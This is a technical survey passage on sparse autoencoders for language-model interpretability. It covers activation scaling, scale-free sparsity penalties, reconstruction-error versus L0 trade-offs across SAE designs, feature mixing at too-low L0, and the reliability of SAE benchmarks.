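If a ReLU unit outputs about 5 on every input, dividing its activations by 50 and multiplying its decoder direction by 50 lowers its average activation to about 0.1. With a target of 0.1, this brings its KL penalty to about zero, even though the unit still fires on every input.

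Fixing the length of each decoder direction prevents the autoencoder from meeting a target average activation by shrinking the activations and lengthening the directions. But the target is then in the units of the inputs, so scaling the inputs changes its effect. The target is also the same for every unit, however rare its concept. A unit that fires on one token in 100,000 would need an activation of 10,000 to average 0.1, while an input with 4,096 entries has a length of only about 64 under Anthropic's scaling.

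Sigmoid units are not fully protected from rescaling either. A unit that varies between 0.05 and 0.15 can carry the same information as one that varies between 0 and 1, if its decoder direction is ten times as long. In Ng's autoencoder, a separate penalty on large weights discourages this, because doubling the length of a direction quadruples its contribution to that penalty. The weight penalty therefore acts as a soft version of the fixed-length rule.

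### Putting two histograms on one scale

Suppose two SAEs receive the same vector of length 50 from a language model. SAE A's training code scales it to length 1, and SAE B's scales it to length 32.

| | SAE A | SAE B |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | 0.2 | 40 |
| Length of the decoder direction | 1 | 0.1 |
| Activation × length | 0.2 | 4 |
| In the language model's own units | 10 | 6.25 |

B's activation is 200 times as large as A's, but it adds less to the reconstruction. To compare the two histograms, we have to multiply each activation by the length of its direction and then undo the input scaling (× 50 for A, × 50/32 for B). For z-scored inputs, we instead multiply each entry of the direction by the standard deviation of the matching input dimension, then multiply the activation by the length of the resulting vector.

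If the activation scales of two SAEs differ by a constant factor, converting them to a common scale only shifts one histogram along a logarithmic axis. If the directions within an SAE have different lengths, the conversion also changes the shape of the pooled histogram. L0 and firing frequencies need no conversion, which is another reason to prefer them for comparisons.

*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, recommends that comparisons of SAEs record the input normalisation, the decoder lengths and whether activations can be negative. It adds that setting a unit to 1 in two different SAEs may not be the same intervention on the language model.

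### Squashing activations into the range from 0 to 1

*Normalizing Sparse Autoencoders* describes an autoencoder designed to make activations independent of the input's scale. Its units apply tanh after the ReLU, so activations lie between 0 and 1, and the decoder directions can have any length.

This alone would bring back the problem of tiny activations with huge directions. The post therefore adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to the pre-activations during training. A pre-activation of 3 that moves by 1 in either direction still gives an activation between 0.96 and 1.00, while a pre-activation of 0.5 that moves by the same amount can give anything from 0 to 0.91. The noise makes small activations unreliable, which should push units towards being either off or close to 1.

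Bounded activations don't grow with the inputs, but the squared error still does. One author compensates by multiplying the L1 penalty by the square of the layer's average input length.

The tests used all the layers of GPT-2 small, with two ordinary runs and two normalised ones.

- **Shrinkage.** The reconstructions were almost as long as the inputs, and clearly longer than the ordinary SAEs'.
- **Input scale.** In the ordinary SAEs, layers with longer inputs tended to have larger activations. The normalised ones showed no significant trend.
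- **L1 and L0.** The two were much closer together, as they should be if most active units are near 1.

The normalised SAEs had slightly higher reconstruction error and took longer to converge, but there was no visible difference in a score for how well GPT-2 predicts text from the reconstructions. When a commenter asked whether the two groups had a similar L0, the author replied that the averages were within a factor of two of each other. Someone warned in reply that such a difference matters a great deal for reconstruction. The author also compared the SAEs on one layer where L0 was almost identical, and again saw no difference. This is better evidence, but it covers one layer of one small model, and the two kinds of SAE also had different penalty weights and learning rates.

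Some units in the normalised SAEs had almost the same decoder direction, unlike those in the ordinary SAEs. The author suspects that they are copies of one direction at different lengths. This makes sense because a unit that is always near 0 or 1 can't represent how strongly its concept is present. An ordinary SAE can represent that strength by the size of a unit's activation, but a normalised SAE has to represent it by which units are active.

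### A penalty with no scale

One can also choose a penalty that ignores scale. Dooms and Gauderis (2025), in *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders*, use the Hoyer density. It takes one unit's activations on all n samples in a batch as a vector z:

$$\text{density}(z) = \frac{\|z\|_1 / \|z\|_2 - 1}{\sqrt{n} - 1}$$

Multiplying z by any constant leaves the density unchanged, so shrinking all of a unit's activations by the same factor does not reduce the penalty. The table shows some values for n = 10,000.

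| The unit's activations | Density |
|---|---|
| Nonzero on one sample only | 0 |
| Equal on 100 samples, otherwise 0 | 0.09 |
| Equal on 1,000 samples, otherwise 0 | 0.31 |
| A bell curve centred on zero | 0.80 |
| Equal on all samples | 1 |

The third and fifth rows are the rare unit and the steady unit from earlier. A penalty on average activation is the same for both, but this penalty is not. For k equal activations, the formula gives (√k − 1)/(√n − 1). The paper gives k divided by the length of the vector as the upper limit for a vector with k nonzero entries, which is too low. In the second row, that limit would be 0.01, but the formula gives 0.09.

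This penalty compares one unit's activations across inputs, whereas the Hoyer-square penalty described earlier compares units on one input. It therefore encourages each unit to fire on few inputs, but does not prevent many units from firing on the same input.

These autoencoders use bilinear units, which multiply two weighted sums of the input, (l·x)(r·x), without a ReLU. A unit's activation can be negative and is almost never exactly zero, so counting nonzero activations would be as uninformative as it is for sigmoid units. The decoder reconstructs all the pairwise products of the input's entries instead of the input itself.

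The effect of a scale-free penalty's weight α still depends on the scale of the inputs. If we double the inputs of a bilinear autoencoder, its squared error grows 16-fold while the density stays the same, so α acts like α/16. This dependence is stronger than L1's. Dooms and Gauderis avoid it by dividing every input by its length. A follow-up, *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues, 2026), divides the error by the squared size of the decoder's reconstruction target.

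On layer 18 of the language model Qwen3-0.6B, raising α from 0 to 0.1 lowered the average density from 0.6 to 0.2 without worsening reconstruction, but raising it further increased the error. At α = 1, the histogram of densities had two peaks, a large one of very sparse units and a small one, with about 2% of the units, that stayed dense despite the penalty.

Dooms and Gauderis also plot 128,000 activations of a single unit, which responds to possessive pronouns such as "their" and "her". About 99% of them are smaller than 0.00002, and the rest form a long tail. They say in the text that the unit comes from an autoencoder without a penalty, but the caption gives α = 1, so it is unclear how much the penalty contributes to the peak near zero.

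The 2026 version subtracts a learned offset from each unit's activations before computing the density. A unit can then have its peak at any value, and the penalty is lower when the unit stays close to that value on most samples. The default α was 0.3. About 10% of the units were dense in the paper's browsable autoencoder, but the model, the design and the penalty weight had all changed since 2025, so the rise from 2% is weak evidence about the offset's effect.

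The follow-up also varied α from 0 to 1 and compared the resulting autoencoders. Individual units matched only 15% to 50% between autoencoders, but the spaces they spanned were more than 90% similar when the sparsity was similar. Neither paper trains the same bilinear autoencoder with an L1 penalty, so we don't know how much shrinkage or how many dead units the Hoyer density prevents.

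## How much reconstruction error does sparsity cost, and how sparse should the code be?

An SAE can nearly always reconstruct its inputs more accurately when more of its units are active. Researchers plot reconstruction error against L0, the average number of active units per input, and usually prefer the design with the lower curve. The curve shows how much error sparsity adds, but it's a poor guide to how sparse the code should be, because the code with the lowest error at a given L0 can be the wrong one.

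### Tracing the curve

Each trained SAE gives one point on the curve. Researchers get the other points by training the same design again with different values of λ, or of k for TopK.

A simple model shows how reconstruction error grows as the code gets sparser. Suppose each input is the sum of 100 perpendicular directions from a much larger set, and the SAE has a unit for every direction in that set. The directions' strengths follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1. An L1 penalty subtracts λ/2 from each activation, while an L0 penalty removes activations below √λ and leaves the rest unchanged. The table gives the error as a share of the input's squared length.

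| L0 | λ for L1 | Error with L1 | λ for L0 | Error with L0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.4 | 15% | 0.5 | 3% |
| 20 | 3.2 | 48% | 2.6 | 22% |
| 10 | 4.6 | 67% | 5.3 | 40% |
| 5 | 6.0 | 80% | 9.0 | 58% |

At each L0, the two penalties keep the same units active, so the whole gap in reconstruction error comes from shrinkage. But an L1 SAE with 50 active units has a lower error than an L0-penalised one with 20, so comparing SAEs at different L0 can make the worse design look better. The Fashion-MNIST losses earlier had the same problem. Using the same λ for both penalties doesn't help, because a λ of 1.4 leaves 50 units active under L1 and about 31 under the L0 penalty.

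Under an L0 penalty, the penalty weight λ is also the steepness of the curve of reconstruction error against L0 where training ends, because a unit stays on only if removing it would raise the error by more than λ. Where the curve bends sharply, many values of λ lead to nearly the same L0.

SAEs being compared should also have the same number of units. Gao and colleagues point out that an SAE with infinitely many units could reconstruct every input perfectly with k = 1 by having a separate unit for each possible input, but it would reveal nothing about the language model.

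### Measuring the error

The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is the squared reconstruction error divided by the squared error from always predicting the average input. It is 0 for a perfect reconstruction and 1 for the constant prediction. Some papers call it normalised squared error, and others report the explained variance, which is 1 − FVU.

FVU values from different inputs are hard to compare. In the middle of GPT-2, a single direction can hold 97% of the variance, so an SAE that reconstructs only that direction has an FVU of 3%. Gao and colleagues subtract the mean of each vector's entries and scale the vector to length one before they measure anything. Their errors are often between 0.3 and 0.6, which would look much worse than results from teams that don't do this.

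The other common measure is how much the language model's loss rises when the SAE's reconstructions replace the vectors at one layer. Gao and colleagues object to the loss-recovered scale from the Gated SAE comparison because its 0% point is the loss when zeros replace the vectors, which damages the model so badly that even poor reconstructions score well. Their 16-million-unit SAE recovers 98.2% of GPT-4's loss on this scale, but with its reconstructions in place, GPT-4 predicts text only about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

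SAEs with similar FVU can raise the language model's loss by different amounts. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes a large set of SAEs that Google trained on its Gemma 3 models. SAEs on the residual stream had roughly the same FVU as SAEs on the outputs of the attention and MLP blocks, but they raised the loss more, presumably because later layers read everything from the residual stream, while each block adds only one contribution to it.

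### ReLU, Gated, TopK and JumpReLU in 2024

Gao and colleagues compared four designs: ReLU with L1, Gated, TopK and ProLU, a relative of JumpReLU with a different approximate gradient. With 32,768 units, TopK had a lower squared error than ReLU and ProLU at the same L0, and about the same error as Gated. At an L0 of 128, its advantage over ReLU grew with the number of units. With 131,072 units, TopK raised GPT-2 small's loss less than all the other designs did, including Gated. Even at the same squared error, TopK reconstructions damaged GPT-2's predictions less.

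Shrinkage explains only part of ReLU's deficit. Re-optimising the sizes of the activations, as described earlier, improved both ReLU and TopK, but TopK stayed ahead. In the simple model above, this correction would have closed the gap. The rest of the deficit must come from which units fire and what their directions are.

They also fitted a formula for the error of TopK SAEs on GPT-4, where n is the number of units:

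$$\text{error} = e^{-0.50}\,k^{0.26}\,n^{-0.017-0.042\ln k} \;+\; e^{-1.32}\,k^{-0.085}$$

The first term shrinks towards zero as n grows, but the second is a minimum that adding units can't lower. These values come from the formula.

| k | 16,384 units | 131,072 units | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| 128 | 0.43 | 0.34 | 0.18 |
| 512 | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.16 |

Going from 32 to 128 active units lowers the error about as much as having eight times as many units in total. Gao and colleagues suspect that the error floor reflects noise or structure that sparse directions can't capture. The formula holds only when k, the number of active units, is small compared with the length of the input vector, since reconstruction becomes trivial as k approaches that length.

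Rajamanoharan and colleagues then compared JumpReLU, TopK and Gated SAEs on Gemma 2 9B. They trained SAEs on three kinds of vectors at each of three layers, using 8 billion tokens per SAE. At equal L0, JumpReLU raised the language model's loss less than Gated did, and about as much as or slightly less than TopK did.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues checked whether this made the units less interpretable. Five people rated 405 units from 81 SAEs without knowing which design each came from, and all three designs got similar ratings. Automated scores for about 1,000 units from each SAE were slightly higher for JumpReLU than for Gated. The researchers call JumpReLU a mild improvement, partly because it takes less compute to train.

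### Larger suites and flexible L0

Measuring reconstruction error at several sparsity levels usually takes one training run per level. Balagansky and colleagues avoided this with the hierarchical loss described earlier, which covers every k up to 128. On layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, a single SAE trained this way had an FVU no higher than that of JumpReLU, TopK and BatchTopK SAEs trained separately for different L0 values. Computing the loss at only every eighth value of k worked just as well.

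An ordinary TopK SAE doesn't adapt well to a smaller k after training. When Balagansky and colleagues trained one at k = 128 and then lowered k, many of its units dropped to firing on fewer than one token in 100,000. The hierarchical SAE kept considerably more units in use. Its automated interpretability score was also about the same at an L0 of 128 as at 32, while the ordinary designs scored lower at 128. Above 128, where the hierarchical loss gave no training signal, BatchTopK kept improving up to about 512.

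For Gemma Scope 2, McDougall and colleagues traced the curve by setting a target L0 directly. Their penalty is

$$\lambda\,\frac{2}{\text{target}}\,(\text{L0} - \text{target})^2$$

The factor 2/target was meant to make the push roughly match an ordinary L0 penalty when L0 is twice the target. By the formula, the push at that point is four times as strong, and the two match when L0 is only 25% above the target. L0 is therefore controlled more tightly than described.

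The released SAEs cover Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, with L0 targets between 10 and 150 and up to about a million units. On the 1-billion-parameter model, raising L0 or adding units lowered the error and had little effect on automated interpretability scores. Adding a penalty on frequent firing, similar to the quadratic-frequency penalty, removed every unit that fired on more than 10% of tokens. So the usual reasons for a low L0, clearer units and fewer dense ones, look weaker for these SAEs than for the earlier ones.

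*ClasSAE* (2026) compares the designs at a much higher target L0 of about 380. The last column gives the share of units that fired at least once on the validation data.

| Design | L0 | Variance explained | Units alive |
|---|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU | 383 | 98.6% | 58% |
| BatchTopK | 381 | 97.3% | 71% |
| TopK | 380 | 97.0% | 46% |
| Matryoshka | 381 | 96.8% | 38% |
| Standard | 346 | 89.9% | 67% |

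Matryoshka SAEs arrange their units in fixed, nested groups and train each group to reconstruct the input without the units outside it. The hierarchical loss also uses nested groups, but it chooses them by how strongly the units fire on each input.

JumpReLU leaves about half as much variance unexplained as BatchTopK, a much clearer lead than on Gemma 2 9B. The standard SAE's FVU is more than three times that of BatchTopK, and its slightly lower L0 (35 fewer active units) is unlikely to account for the gap. BatchTopK keeps the most units alive, so a researcher who wants to cover many concepts might reasonably prefer it to JumpReLU, although the table doesn't show the quality of the extra units.

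### When the correct code has the higher error

All these comparisons assume that a lower error at the same L0 is better. David Chanin and Adrià Garriga-Alonso tested this assumption in *Sparse but Wrong*, using artificial inputs built from known directions, which they call features. A perfect SAE would have one unit for each feature.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's smallest test had five perpendicular features. Each occurred on 40% of inputs, so an input contained two on average. One feature tended to occur with each of the others. An SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five features exactly. They started a second SAE at the correct solution and trained it with an L0 of 1.8, which BatchTopK allows because it fixes only the average number of active units. The units for the other four features each gained a component of the feature that tended to occur with them. When the correlations were negative,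 the units gained a negative component instead.

An SAE that is too sparse to use a unit for feature B can lower its reconstruction error by including part of B in the unit for a correlated feature A. Suppose B has a strength of 1 and occurs on 60% of the inputs that contain A and on 20% of the others. Without a unit for B, the best constant estimate of B's strength is 0.6 when A's unit is on and 0.2 when it is off. The decoder bias can supply the 0.2, and A's unit can supply the other 0.4 if its direction includes 0.4 of B. On inputs with A, including B in that direction lowers the average squared error along B from 0.40 to 0.24.

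In general, the best amount of B to mix into A's unit is

$$P(B \mid A) - P(B \mid \text{no } A)$$

The best amount of B to mix into A's unit is zero when the two features are independent and negative when they occur together less often than chance. If B occurs on 5% of inputs with A and 25% of inputs without it, the best amount is −0.2. Most pairs of concepts in language rarely occur together, so negative mixtures could be very common. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso imagine a unit for French poetry that contains a meaningless negative component of Harry Potter. If the SAE can also use a unit for B, that unit can reconstruct B exactly, and the mixture has no advantage.

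Next they used 50 features, of which 11 were active on an average input. An SAE with an L0 of 11 learned the correct features. At an L0 of 5, the trained SAE had a squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for an SAE with the correct directions and the same L0. At an L0 of 1 or 2, the trained SAE explained more than twice as much variance as the one with the correct directions, though its units hardly resembled the features.

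The correct SAE had higher reconstruction error at every L0 below 11. A researcher who found the right directions and judged them by reconstruction error at an L0 of 5 would therefore discard them.

Setting L0 too high also caused mixing, but in fewer units. At an L0 of 18, many units were still correct, whereas at 5 every unit was affected. This is a reason to err on the high side when the right value is uncertain.

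### Looking for the right L0

Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso looked for a sign of mixing in the SAE itself. They subtract the decoder bias from each input and project the result onto each unit's decoder direction. Like activations, these decoder projections have one value for every unit and input, but they can be negative and are computed even for units that are off.

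If each direction represents one feature, most projections should be close to zero, because most features are absent from any input. A direction that mixes many features has a sizeable projection whenever one of them is present, so mixing widens the hump around zero in the distribution of projections.

To turn this into a score, they pool the projections from a batch of b inputs, sort them from largest to smallest, and take the value at position n × b. They choose n well above any plausible L0, so the value should belong to a unit that is off. A lower score suggests less mixing. With 50 features, the score was lowest at the true L0 of 11 for both n = 12 and n = 18. The score was nearly flat just above 11, so it detects an L0 that is slightly too low more reliably than one slightly too high.

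They then trained SAEs with 32,768 units on real language models. For layer 5 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 7 of Llama 3.2 1B, the score rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. For BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, the score was lowest at an L0 of about 200 to 250. The histograms of projections at that layer changed in a less regular way.

| L0 | Histogram of decoder projections |
|---|---|
| 10 | Wide hump around zero |
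| 200 | Much narrower hump |
| 750 | Narrower still, but with a second large hump starting above 10 |
| 2,000 | Wide hump around zero |

In the 750 row, some units seem to have become cleaner while others had begun to mix features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that this L0 is too high for some units and still too low for others, since the best operating point can differ between units. JumpReLU, unlike BatchTopK, can set a separate threshold for each unit. That would explain why JumpReLU SAEs did much better than BatchTopK at high L0 in the next test, but Chanin and Garriga-Alonso didn't check individual units to confirm it.

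The test was sparse probing, which trains a simple classifier to detect a labelled property, such as the language of a text, from only a few units. Across more than 100 such tasks, performance peaked at about the L0 where the projection score began to rise sharply. This is the best evidence that the score is meaningful in a real model, because the score was chosen without using these tasks.

The score is hard to interpret for language models. With n = 16,000 out of 32,768 units, it is close to the median of the projections. If the projections were normally distributed around zero, the score would be only about 3% of their standard deviation, so a slight shift in their mean could affect it more than a change in their spread. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso consider the score an imperfect guide, and note that it isn't always high when L0 is too high. They found that the average cosine similarity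 between decoder directions also works. Either measure requires a series of SAEs with different L0.

JumpReLU may make the search easier. On the artificial data, a wide range of penalty weights gave an L0 close to the true value of 11. We would expect this if the error curve bends sharply at that value, since each unit added up to that point captures a real feature and each later one captures very little.

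Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that most SAEs in use are too sparse, as many public ones have an L0 below 100. The Gemma Scope 2 targets are all below 200, but they aren't necessarily too low, because the right L0 could depend on the language model, the layer and the number of units.

Other measures give different answers. For GPT-2 small, Gao and colleagues found that a higher L0 made units harder to explain with short token patterns, but it improved the detection of known properties by single units and concentrated the effect of removing a unit on fewer output tokens. These two improvements reversed at k = 512, where many units were dense. Someone who wants short explanations would therefore choose a smaller k than someone who wants to detect particular properties.

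### Does a lower error mean better units?

An SAE can achieve a good trade-off between reconstruction error and sparsity while using its units unevenly. The TopK SAE that explained more variance than the adaptive L1 design of Chaudhry and colleagues got 86% of its total activation from 10% of its units. Some of its decoder directions were nearly identical, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99.

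Artificial data allows a direct check. *SynthSAEBench*, also by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, has 16,384 known features in vectors of 768 entries, with an average of 34 features active in each vector. Some features occur together more often than chance, and 10,880 of them form 128 trees, in which a feature can occur only if its parent does, as "golden retriever" would require "dog". The SAEs have only 4,096 units, because a real language model probably also has more features than any SAE has units.

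The benchmark measures how well decoder directions match the known features and how well each unit's firing detects its feature. The detection score, F1, combines precision (the share of firings that are correct) with recall (the share of the feature's occurrences that the unit detects). It is 1 for a perfect detector.

Matryoshka SAEs scored best on both tests despite poor reconstruction. Matching Pursuit SAEs had the lowest reconstruction error but scored poorly. They choose units one at a time, each time taking the direction that best fits the remaining error. JumpReLU and BatchTopK performed similarly on every measure, as they usually do on language models.

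To find out what Matching Pursuit was fitting, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso reduced the dimension of the vectors, which forces the features to overlap more. As the overlap grew, the other designs explained less variance, but Matching Pursuit explained more, even though its units matched the features less well. Its search therefore seems to improve the fit by using accidental overlaps between directions. Stronger correlations between features generally had a similar but milder effect, raising explained variance and slightly lowering F1. This fits the mixing in their earlier experiments.

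Matryoshka had the highest F1 of any design, about 0.88, while classifiers trained with the correct labels averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most frequent features. Raising L0 increased recall and lowered precision, so it mostly replaced missed features with false detections.

The benchmark's features are linear directions by design, which favours SAEs, and its settings for correlation and overlap are guesses about real models. The data's true L0 of 34 also isn't necessarily the best L0 for the SAE. The 50-feature experiment had as many units as features, but here three-quarters of the features can't have a unit of their own, so some mixing is unavoidable at any L0.

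On real language models, researchers have to rely on indirect scores. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audited six from SAEBench, a standard test suite. Two, which measure what happens to a classifier when certain units are switched off, failed badly. Both could fall as training continued, and one ranked a perfect SAE for artificial data below 11 of 35 trained ones. Sparse probing was the most reliable, especially a version with 113 datasets, but no score separated SAEs as clearly and consistently as squared error did. Among four similar Matryoshka designs, several scores ranked a different one first for each of three random seeds.

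The audit also slightly weakens the earlier match between sparse probing and the projection score. A probe can learn its own cut-off for each unit, so it doesn't penalise units for firing too often, and the L0 at which probing performance peaks may therefore be higher than the best L0. On the simplest tasks with artificial data, probing accuracy was also above 99% for almost every trained SAE, even though their directions matched the true features to very different degrees.

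*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* recommends reporting reconstruction, sparsity, the ability to distinguish meanings and the language model's loss separately, without using one as a proxy for another. Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind deprioritised basic SAE research in 2025 after SAE-based classifiers did worse than ordinary linear ones at recognising harmful requests with unfamiliar jailbreaks. They advised others to put much less effort into improving the trade-off between reconstruction error and L0.
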